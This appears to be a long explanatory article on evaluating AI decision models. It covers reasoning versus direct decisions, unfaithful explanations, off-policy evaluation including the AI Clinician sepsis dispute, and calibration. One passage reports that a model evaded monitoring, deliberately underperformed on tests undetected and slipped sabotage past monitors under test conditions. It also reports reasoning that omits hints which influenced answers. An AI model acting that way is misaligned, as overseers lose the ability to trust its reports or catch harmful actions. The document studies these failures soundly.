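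They then tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model made eight attempts at each case, and the method compared each attempt's reward r_i with the average of the group:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_8)/8

Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Suppose the assistant should speak, and it does so in two of its eight attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.25, so A_i is +0.75 for the two correct attempts and −0.25 for the others. But if the assistant stays silent in all eight, every reward and every A_i is 0, so the model learns nothing from its mistake. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the attempts earned the same reward.

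This can't be the whole explanation. Mendi and Bent doubled the number of attempts and made them more varied, so that only about 3 in 16 groups gave no signal, but the scores still levelled off at roughly the same point. Perhaps the groups that still gave no signal contained the hardest cases, or perhaps a model of this size can't reason well enough about when to speak. A bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning didn't help either.

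Some of the missed moments were due to the model's threshold for interrupting. Weighting misses more heavily than needless interruptions reduced misses to 15.8%, but the model then interrupted at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

The miss rates are rough because the test had only 38 moments when the assistant should have spoken. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 21% for the trained direct version and from 41% to 74% for the untrained reasoning version. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the conversations were synthetic, and each contained a gap in knowledge for the assistant to fill, so we don't know how the versions would compare in a real meeting. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, showed the same pattern on a smaller sample, but today's best models may reason about such decisions much better.

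### Familiar rules and new ones

Why2Speak tested the trained version on the same kind of conversation used to train it. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also tested a model on rules that were not in its training data. The model, a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters, reads a company's written rules and a customer's request and chooses one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, looking something up, refusing, or passing the case to a person.

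On 2,800 cases like those in its training, the model chose correctly 94.14% of the time when it answered directly and 93.46% when it reasoned first. Han and colleagues did not detect a difference in accuracy, but they caution that this doesn't prove the two are equally accurate. The two versions also gave their answers in different formats. Speed and consistency differed far more clearly. A direct decision typically took 85 milliseconds and a reasoned one 8.89 seconds. When the researchers restarted the model and ran the same cases again, 0.29% of the direct decisions changed, compared with 3.00% of the reasoned ones.

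The test of unfamiliar rules used 300 cases in which a program calculated the correct action from hidden facts. Other models then turned the facts into text without seeing the answer. On these cases, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.7% to 88.0%, a gain of 17.3 points (95% interval 12.3 to 23.0). When different models rewrote the same cases, the gain was 21.8 points.

Some cases came in pairs that differed in a single fact. In one pair, a customer asks about the status of a life insurance claim. The assistant should answer if the notes list the documents as under review, but look up the status if the notes mark it as needing a check. The direct version got both cases right in 36.7% of the pairs, and the reasoning version did so in 80.0%.

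Han and colleagues also tried to teach the model the distinctions it was missing by training it on contrasting examples. These raised accuracy without reasoning by 17.5 and 20.0 points on two of the distinctions they covered, compared with the same amount of random training data. On a distinction the examples left out, the estimated gain was 4.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. So this kind of training can substitute for reasoning when developers know in advance which distinctions the model will need. All of these results come from one model and artificial company rules.

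The two studies are fairly consistent. In both, reasoning helped when the model had no training for the decision, and neither found a benefit when the model had been trained for it. Written reasoning seems to partly make up for missing training.

The direct version's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need written reasoning, because on unfamiliar rules the model was often confident and wrong. In exploratory work, Han and colleagues found that disagreement among several low-compute models that don't reason was much better at predicting whether reasoning would help. It scored 0.922, against 0.743 for confidence, on the same scale from guessing to perfect. They exclude this result from their claims because they found it by exploring the test cases, and they plan to check it on new ones. Until they have, disagreement is a promising way to decide which cases to pass to a slower model, but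 not something an approver should rely on.

### Explanations after the fact

An explanation given after a decision can't make that decision worse, but people's explanations are unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs.

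They probably overstated their case. Critics found statistical problems in some of the studies, and according to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims went too far. The nurses who sensed infections in newborns eventually named real cues, but researchers still had to confirm them independently.

Language models can also describe a method they didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts written by people,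 and learned to do addition separately. The method it described is a correct way to add, so checking the explanation for errors would not have revealed the mismatch.

A decision model such as Jev generates no text, so it can't offer even this much. The shop would have to ask another model why Jev refused a claim, and that model would be like a bystander explaining someone else's choice of stockings.

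Thinking about reasons before making a judgment can change the judgment, both in people and in Why2Speak. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. The suggested explanation, reported in JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, is that looking for reasons drew the students' attention to noticeable but irrelevant features.

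It's debatable whether students should like the jams that experts rate highly, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of mind isn't harmful in itself. In the chess study by Moxley and colleagues, players chose better moves when they deliberated, but they were examining the position rather than their feelings about it. Any change of mind caused by stating reasons is a problem for an approver, because the judge's record comes from judgments made without stating them.

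### What the text leaves out

Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but so may things the reasoning doesn't mention. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint in cases where it changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight reasoning models. Earlier tests found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

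In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a customer who sees only the answer would usually not learn of the hint. The exact rates depend on the counting method, and Young notes that three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

A reviewer also needs to know which parts of the reasoning mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured this for solutions to maths problems in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. After every step, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as how much it changed that share. In one solution, the model wrote twice, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first of these steps did not change the share, but the second raised it from about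 52% to 94%.

In Du and colleagues' main test, only about 2% of the steps made a clear difference, although a step can also score zero because the model was almost certain to write it anyway. They then trained language models to judge which steps were important from the text alone. Of the steps that the better judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in solutions with a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in solutions with a correct answer. The solutions came from a small model, and human reviewers may do better. But most of the decisions a reviewer reads will be correct, and these judges did worst on correct solutions.

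A newer model's written reasoning can reveal less than an older one's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

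OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. But the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* reports a decline on OpenAI's standard monitoring tests. Some experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) worry most that other companies will copy Astra's design and take it further, until none of the reasoning is readable.

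### Choosing between direct and reasoned decisions

If the aim is better decisions, the shop should run the direct and reasoning versions on the same past claims and compare the results separately for familiar and unfamiliar types. For ordinary claims, a well-trained direct version will probably do as well. Reasoning is worth trying for refurbished phones, which the shop has only recently started selling. If it brought the same 17.3-point gain as in Han and colleagues' test, the shop would make about 35 fewer errors on 200 such claims a month, worth roughly 1,400 euros. No customer would mind the nine-second wait.

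At five images a second, the robot arm has 200 milliseconds per movement, which is too short for written reasoning. It could reason in writing only before it starts, for example about which object to pick up first, so its individual movements would still have no written reasons.

The shop has to test whichever version it chooses, because a good record with reasoning switched off doesn't carry over when it's switched on, or vice versa.

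If the aim is oversight, the reasoning is most useful as a list of statements to check. Suppose the model writes that the serial number in the photo doesn't match the order. A clerk can confirm this in seconds, and the customer can contest it. If it's true, it is a good ground for refusing the claim, even if the model's decision was based on something else. Neither the clerk nor the customer can check a vague statement such as "The customer's account seems inconsistent."

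The reasoning can't rule out other influences on the decision, so the shop has to test for them by changing the input. It could add to some claims a sentence saying a manager has already approved the refund, then count how many decisions change and how often the reasoning mentions the sentence.

Written reasoning is most likely to mislead when it is fluent and the reviewer is busy. The shop can test whether the reasoning misleads its clerks by giving them a sample of past claims with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong, and showing the reasoning for a random half. If the clerks catch fewer errors when it is shown, they should decide on each claim before they see the reasoning.

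## Testing the policy against recorded decisions

Replaying last year's claims gives only limited evidence for comparing two versions of the refund policy, though it seems easy and harmless. Each record shows only what happened after the action the shop took. If the shop refused a claim, the file rarely shows whether paying it would have been right.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

The selective labels problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Bail is the standard example, because a court can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge has released that defendant (*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, 2022). Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, when only some patients get the test that settles whether they have a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective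 Labels* (2026) cites 2023 research in which evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes gave a substantially wrong picture of how it would perform on everyone else.

The shop would make the same mistake if it tested a new model only on claims it had paid and audited. Those claims met the old policy's standard for approval, so they are probably easier to judge than the claims it refused.

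Because of this problem, records can support making a policy stricter much more easily than making it more generous. Suppose that, out of 10,000 past claims, the old and new versions would both pay 8,000 and both refuse 1,000. The new version would refuse 400 claims that the shop paid, and pay 600 that the shop refused. The shop can audit the 400 to find out how many were false. It has almost no evidence about the 600 apart from appeals, and customers who appeal aren't typical.

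### Reweighting the old decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. It relies on cases in which the old policy took the action the new one would take.

The shop first needs a score r, in euros, for each recorded decision. It can score each decision relative to refusal, so that it doesn't need to know whether a refused claim was valid. A refusal then scores 0, paying a valid claim scores +40 because it avoids a wrong refusal, and paying a false claim scores −40. The shop still has to audit the paid claims to find out which were valid.

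Let r(s, a) be the average score of action a in situation s. If the new policy made the decisions, the expected score would be Σ_a π_new(a | s) · r(s, a). In the records, however, action a occurs with the old policy's probability, π_old(a | s). To correct for this, we multiply each recorded score by an importance weight, the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one:

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

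The old probability then cancels:

Σ_a π_old(a | s) · w · r(s, a) = Σ_a π_new(a | s) · r(s, a)

So the average of w · r over all the records is an estimate of the new policy's value.

For example, suppose 1,000 past claims had blurred photos. The old policy paid each one at random with a probability of 0.2. It paid 200, and an audit found 150 of them valid and 50 false. Paying a valid claim scores 40 euros, paying a false one scores −40, and refusing a claim scores 0. The new policy would pay with a probability of 0.6, so each paid claim gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each refused one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted scores add up to 3 × (150 × 40 − 50 × 40) = 12,000 euros, or 12 euros per claim, compared with 4 euros per claim under the old policy.

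The plain average is right in the long run but can be far off in a small sample. Suppose the old policy had happened to pay 240 of the claims, 180 of them valid. The estimate would be 14.40 euros, although the true value is still 12. The weights now add up to 1,100, which shows that paid claims are overrepresented. Weighted importance sampling divides by this total instead of by the number of records:

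V = Σ w·r / Σ w

This gives 13.09 euros. The weighted estimate has a small bias that disappears as records accumulate, and it always lies between the lowest and highest scores in the data.

The weights also show how much evidence there really is. The effective sample size is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the original 1,000 claims, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 9 + 800 × 0.25) = 500. The estimate is roughly as precise as if the shop had watched the new policy handle 500 claims. If the new policy paid every blurred claim, the refused ones would get a weight of zero and the effective sample size would drop to 200.

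### Adding a model of outcomes

The shop could also train a model q(s, a) to predict the score of each action and use it to fill in what the records lack. The doubly robust estimator combines this model with the weights:

V = (1/N) Σ_i [ Σ_a π_new(a | s_i) · q(s_i, a) + w_i · (r_i − q(s_i, a_i)) ]

A doubly robust estimate starts with an outcome model's prediction of how the new policy would do, then uses the recorded outcomes to correct the model's errors. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) proved that this estimate is accurate if either the outcome model or the model of the old policy is good.

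In the blurred-photo example, paying a claim is worth 20 euros on average. The table shows what happens if the outcome model predicts 10 euros instead, if the shop wrongly believes the old policy paid with probability 0.3, or if both errors occur.

| What is wrong | Weights alone | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Old probabilities | 8 | 12 | 12 |
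| Both | 8 | 6 | 10 |

The estimator offers two chances to be right, but no protection if both parts are wrong.

### What has to be true

These methods need overlap: the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption when outcomes are observed only for some decisions, because the outcomes of cases that people find easy to refuse are never observed.

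A program with fixed thresholds has the same problem. If the model gives a claim a 0.97 probability of being valid, the program pays it every time, so π_old(pay | s) is 1, though it would be easy to put 0.97 into the formula by mistake. The shop can create overlap by paying a random one in 20 of the claims it would otherwise refuse. With 1,600 refusals a month, it would make 80 such payments, costing at most 3,200 euros in total, some of which would go to honest customers.

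The evaluator also has to know the old probabilities, or at least be able to estimate them. A program can log its probabilities exactly. For clerks or doctors, the evaluator has to estimate them from past behaviour, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the result depends critically on how good those estimates are.

The most troublesome assumption is that nothing outside the record influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose the old decisions on blurred photos came from clerks who phoned the customers and paid the 200 who sounded honest. Of the paid claims, 75% were valid, but perhaps only 30% of the other 800 were. The new policy has no access to the calls, so it would be choosing from all 1,000 claims, of which 39% are valid. It would lose 5.28 euros per claim, while the formula would still give a gain of 12.

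Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, note that no statistical test can establish that the record includes every such influence, so somebody who knows the work has to judge. If the clerks did know more than the record shows, the data may support only a range for the policy's value, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains for decisions made by judges. In the refund example, any number of the 800 refused claims, from none to all, might have been valid, so the new policy's value could be anywhere from −16.80 to +21.60 euros per claim.

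That range is too wide to be useful, but the shop can narrow it by assuming a limit on how much the hidden information matters. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) tested this on simulated sepsis patients. One of its estimators put the policy's value at 0.532 with no allowance for hidden influences. The worst-case estimate was 0.515 when hidden influences could make any change in a patient's state up to twice or half as likely, and 0.338 when the factor was four. An approver can then ask whether a factor of four is realistic.

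### Why long sequences use up the data

A refund is usually a single decision. A hospital patient or a robot's attempt to pick up a jar involves many, and the weight of the whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step:

w = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

Suppose each record has ten steps, the new policy is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given situation), and the old policy chose that action with a probability of 0.5 at each step. A record that matches the new policy at all ten steps has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a record with any mismatch has a weight of zero. On average, one record in 1,024 matches throughout, so only about ten of 10,000 records count toward the estimate. If the records were of patients, one more death among those ten would raise the estimated mortality by about ten percentage points.

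Many more records match when the policies are more similar. With 90% agreement per step, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would match. But the robot arm makes 100 movements in a 20-second attempt, so even 95% agreement would leave only about 59 matching records. Its movements are also continuous quantities, such as 2.13 cm forward, so exact matches are very rare. Engineers can use old records to help choose which objects to test, but they have to measure the arm's success rate in trials where the new policy itself acts.

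### The AI Clinician

The best-known example of these difficulties is a system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but the right doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) claimed that a policy learned from hospital records chose better treatments, on average, than doctors did.

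The researchers started with 17,083 admissions at a Boston hospital and divided each patient's data into four-hour periods. A clustering algorithm sorted the periods into 750 patient states, and the researchers defined 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, gave a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and calculated the best treatment for each state.

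The researchers then used weighted importance sampling on 79,073 admissions from other American intensive care units, and estimated the value of the AI policy at 84.5 and the doctors' policy at 56.9. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. The Engineer reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time, but no patient had received a treatment because the system recommended it.

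### What the critics found

Gottesman and colleagues had published a warning about such evaluations a few months earlier. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, were co-authors. The team trained a similar policy on records from the same database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², cannot exceed the number of non-zero weights, so it may have been even smaller.

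The AI Clinician's developers avoided zero weights by evaluating a slightly randomised version of their policy, which took the recommended action 99% of the time. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a recorded action that matches the recommendation still gets about 2,400 times the weight of an equally common one that doesn't. Every patient is included, but those with several mismatches barely affect the result.

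A more obvious warning sign was that doing nothing scored well. With one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tried, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to outperform all the others. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that giving no drugs also beat the doctors in most of the 500 models the AI Clinician's developers had built. This happened because the only patients whose records match a no-treatment policy are those whom doctors left untreated, and they were the healthiest.

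Jeter and colleagues think the same bias favoured the AI policy. When a very sick patient dies despite treatment, the death counts against the doctors. If the policy would have treated that patient differently, the death has almost no weight in the policy's score, whether or not its treatment would have helped.

Replying in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy's estimate benefits in the same way. If it did, they argued, the AI policy would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This answer seems incomplete. It shows that the two policies differ, but the evaluation can still favour a policy that recommends drugs if the patients whose treatment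 matched it were healthier than average. If a method can rank leaving sepsis patients untreated above the care they got, its other rankings need independent support.

The reply is stronger in its objection to the example from Jeter and colleagues, who rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment. They used data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and one-hour periods instead of four-hour ones. One patient's case in such a different model is weak evidence about the original.

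The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is also weaker evidence for a policy than it seems. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses for their own policy, and found the expected U-shape with the lowest mortality at zero. They got the same shape for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. For the policy that never treats, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more and die more often. The random policy produced the shape because most of the groups into which the researchers had divided the doses corresponded to doses close to zero.

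The results also depended on seemingly minor technical choices. Gottesman and colleagues repeatedly clustered patients into 100 states from different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed on only 26% of treatments. The AI Clinician's developers tested their estimate by rebuilding the model of the doctors' behaviour 500 times, and the AI policy did clearly better in 66.4% of the versions.

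The records were not enough to determine whether following the AI Clinician's advice would save lives, but none of this shows that the advice is bad. Its developers called the system a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for use on patients, and described off-policy evaluation as a very difficult problem.

### Sepsis research since then

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) presents another sepsis policy but reports no off-policy estimate of its value, because such an estimate could be misleadingly high for a policy that withholds treatment from critical patients.

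Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a different model on 6,928 patients, but they also looked at subgroups. Overall, the model's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal values in many organ systems, it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors'. That deficit could be due to chance (−6.24 to 1.38), but the policy probably does compare less favorably with the doctors' for these patients than for the others.

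They then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases and had five sepsis experts rate the possible treatments. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's recommendation would have done so 31.8% of the time, but physicians who saw the recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, often by adjusting it. The improvement over physicians without advice wasn't statistically significant, and the experts' ratings are only a substitute for measuring survival. Still, the experiment shows a gap in the replay method, which estimates what would happen if everyone obeyed the model, while a hospital or shop that keeps people involved needs to know how they would use the model's advice.

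The AI Clinician has moved slowly towards clinical use. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a first study in British hospitals in "shadow mode", in which the system makes recommendations that the doctors on duty don't see. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* gives the aim as confirming that the software runs reliably in a working intensive care unit. A second study, registered as Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system at the bedside in four units with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. A 2026 copy of the registry entry lists this study as not yet enrolling, and neither study appears to have published results. Eight years after the original claim, there seems to be no trial showing whether the system helps patients.

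### A procedure for the shop

The shop can avoid many of these problems, because its decisions are single steps and it controls the program that makes them. But it has to start logging on the first day, since it can't reconstruct most of this information later.

| What to log | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|
| The message, order record and photo exactly as the policy received them | A new policy has to decide on the same input |
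| Versions of the model, questions, thresholds and code | Together they make up the old policy |
| The probability that the whole program would take each action, including any random payments | This goes into the denominator of the weights |
| The action taken, and any clerk's change with the reason | The clerk may know something the record lacks |
| The outcome, its date, and the claim's chance of being audited | Some outcomes arrive late, and audited claims need weights too if auditors choose some kinds more often |

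Before making any estimates, the shop should count the claims on which the new policy would take an action that the old one could never have taken. It should report the number and total value of those claims, but no estimate for them. It should also decline to give a single figure if clerks relied on phone calls or other unrecorded information.

The shop should choose a minimum effective sample size in advance. At 100, an observed error rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%, which is probably too wide a range to justify approving a policy that handles 10,000 claims a month. The shop should also score a few crude policies, such as paying everyone or tossing a coin. If paying everyone scores best, it's more likely that the audits are missing fraud than that the customers are unusually honest.

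The report to the approver should put the estimate next to the old policy's result and include the uncertainty, the effective sample size and any claims left out. For the randomly paid blurred-photo claims, it could list an estimated gain of 12 euros per claim for the new policy (95% interval about 9 to 15, effective sample size 500 out of 1,000), compared with 4 euros for the old one. It should also give separate results for groups where the new policy might do worse, such as refurbished phones, even if some of those groups are too small for an estimate.

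The figure is also reliable only if customers keep behaving as they did under the old policy, and they may stop doing so once they learn that the shop now pays most claims that include blurred photos.

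## Testing whether the policy's probabilities can be acted on

Recorded decisions can show how well the refund policy does on average, but for a new claim, a reviewer usually sees only the policy's answer and a probability, such as "valid, 0.85". If the probability is inaccurate, the shop's program may take the wrong action even if the answer is right.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose a wrong payment costs the shop 90 euros in all and a wrong refusal only 10, because most honest customers appeal and get their money after all. If a claim is valid with probability p, paying it costs 90(1 − p) euros on average and refusing it costs 10p. Paying is cheaper when 90(1 − p) < 10p, which means p > 0.9. In general,

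threshold = cost of a wrong payment / (cost of a wrong payment + cost of a wrong refusal)

If a wrong yes and a wrong no each cost 40 euros, the threshold is 0.5. The 85% threshold in the refund example from Tom's Hardware would suit only a company that loses about 5.7 times as much from a wrong yes as from a wrong no.

Suppose the model gives a 0.85 probability of being valid to claims that are valid 95% of the time. The program refuses them at an expected cost of 9.50 euros each, when paying them would have cost an expected 4.50. A test of accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model's preferred answer, "valid", is right 95% of the time.

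The same error may do no harm if the program can also pass claims to a clerk. If a clerk costs 3 euros per claim and never makes mistakes, the program should pay only when the probability is above 0.967 and refuse only when it is below 0.3. A claim then goes to the clerk whether the model gives it a probability of 0.85 or 0.95.

### Measuring calibration

A policy is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims it rates at 0.8 turn out to be valid. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Evaluators sort the N answers into bins by stated probability, often 15 bins of equal width. For each bin b, they compare the average stated probability, conf(b), with the share of correct answers, acc(b), and weight the gap by the number of answers n_b:

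ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) gives such figures for Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the upper bins.

| Stated probability | Jev: answers | Average stated | Correct | Luna: answers | Average stated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 79 | 64.2% | 58.2% | 39 | 64.6% | 48.7% |
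| 0.7 to 0.8 | 77 | 75.3% | 67.5% | 64 | 73.6% | 65.6% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 118 | 85.0% | 88.1% | 82 | 85.1% | 76.8% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 877 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 979 | 99.1% | 97.3% |

Luna's gap in the top bin is only 1.8 percentage points, but 26 of the answers in that bin were wrong, while its probabilities implied about 9. If each error were a 90-euro payment, the shop would pay 2,340 euros instead of about 810.

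A low ECE doesn't mean that a policy is useful. If 70% of all claims are valid and a policy returns 0.7 every time, its ECE is zero, but it can't tell a good claim from a bad one. The Brier score takes this into account. For a yes/no question it is the average squared distance between the stated probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

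The policy that always returns 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.21. Another policy might return 0.9 for a large group of the same claims, 90% of which are valid, and 0.1 for the rest, 10% of which are valid. It is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.09. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports a real example, in which the small model Intern-Decision-2B was better calibrated than Jev, with an ECE of 0.021 against 0.053. Jev was far more useful, because it chose the right answer 78.4% of the time and the small model only 55.7%.

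### Allowing for chance

Even a perfectly calibrated policy has a calibration error above zero on a finite sample. Suppose it gives each of 100 claims a probability of 0.8. The share of valid claims then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and its average distance from 0.8 is about 0.03. The ECE averages the absolute distances across bins, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out.

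*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get. The researchers kept the model's stated probabilities, used them to draw a random outcome for each answer, and calculated the ECE, averaging the result over 200 repetitions. With 500 questions, this floor ranged from 0.002 when the answers were nearly certain to 0.049 when the probability was spread over several levels. A measured ECE of 0.05 could therefore be close to perfect on one set of questions and far from it on another. The paper reports the ratio of the measured ECE to the floor, which is about 1 for a perfectly calibrated model but may reach 1.5 by chance.

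*ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids the problem by generating texts for which the exact probability of each answer is known, so evaluators can compare each stated probability with the true one. The shop can't do that with real claims, because each claim is either valid or not.

### Accuracy on the surest cases

In selective prediction, a policy decides only the cases it is surest of and abstains on the rest. Evaluators rank the answers by confidence and measure accuracy on, say, the top half. Jev's confidence is fairly good evidence of its accuracy, unlike a person's. On messages from bank customers, Deußer and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 79.7% on all messages to 96.3% on the surest half. On a set of tweets sorted by emotion, it rose from 58.5% to 73.3%, which most companies would still find too low.

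Selective prediction depends only on how a model ranks its answers by confidence, so a badly calibrated model can do it well. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García (2026) tested Jev on 1,373 medical exam questions. Jev gave 52.9% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 93.4% of those were correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was equally accurate on a similar share of the questions, although Jev was better calibrated.

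In Madrid-García's tests, "I don't know or cannot answer" was the correct option for 162 questions. Jev chose it for only 10.5% of them, and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. A reviewer therefore can't rely on either model to indicate that a file lacks the necessary information.

### Jev on 37 public datasets

According to Almeida, TypeSafe AI trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, so calibration is a large part of what the company is selling. Deußer and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bonn, tested Jev's calibration on 37 public datasets ranging from film reviews to contract clauses. They wrote one question template per dataset, kept it unchanged, and sent 346,009 requests for less than 10 dollars.

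When Jev had to choose among options, its probabilities were well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. It was somewhat overconfident on 20 of them. Calibration was worst where Jev was least accurate, with an ECE of 0.279 on the emotion tweets.

Single yes/no questions had the opposite problem. Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.465, but the answer was yes 51.8% of the time. In a small test on prompt injection, a threshold of 0.5 produced no false alarms but missed half the attacks. Jev nearly always gave attacks a higher probability than harmless messages, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks.

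When one request contained many yes/no questions about rare labels, Jev's probabilities were too high, averaging 0.209 when only 4.1% of the correct answers were yes. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't account for the fact that a comment rarely expresses more than one or two of the 28 emotions.

Deußer and colleagues then used up to 1,000 labelled examples per dataset to choose a better threshold for each question. This raised the F1 score for spotting unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75. It didn't help find clauses that are void under German law, because Jev often failed to distinguish them from valid ones, which no threshold can fix. The shop could tune its threshold in the same way, but it should minimise cost in euros rather than maximise the F1 score.

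Jev did much worse when it had to choose one action after another. In a text game about household tasks, it completed 35.1% of 134 games, and 44.7% of its steps repeated one of the previous two. Its average stated probability was 0.43, but its actions matched an expert program's on 17.9% of steps. The expert's search order is partly arbitrary, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Qwen completed 54.5% of these games but was even more overconfident.

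In a game on slippery ice, Jev gave an average probability of 0.70 to its correct moves and 0.69 to its wrong ones. It kept heading straight for the goal, past holes it could slip into. The problem largely disappeared when each option listed where the move could end. In blackjack, where all the relevant information is visible, Jev chose the best action 90% of the time, and 99.9% of the time when it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9.

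When a decision model chooses the robot arm's next step, ordinary code should track failed grasps and describe what each option would lead to. Otherwise the arm may try the same grasp on the same jar until somebody stops it.

### Rewording a rule and removing a fact

Sharma and colleagues wrote seven programs, instead of using public datasets, that generate new support tickets, emails, logs and similar texts and calculate the correct answer from a stated rule. For priority, a ticket gets 0 to 2 points for the urgency of the issue, plus one if the customer is angry and one if the customer has a gold or enterprise account, for a maximum of 4. A request to change an email address gets 1 point for urgency, so it scores 3 if it comes from an angry enterprise customer.

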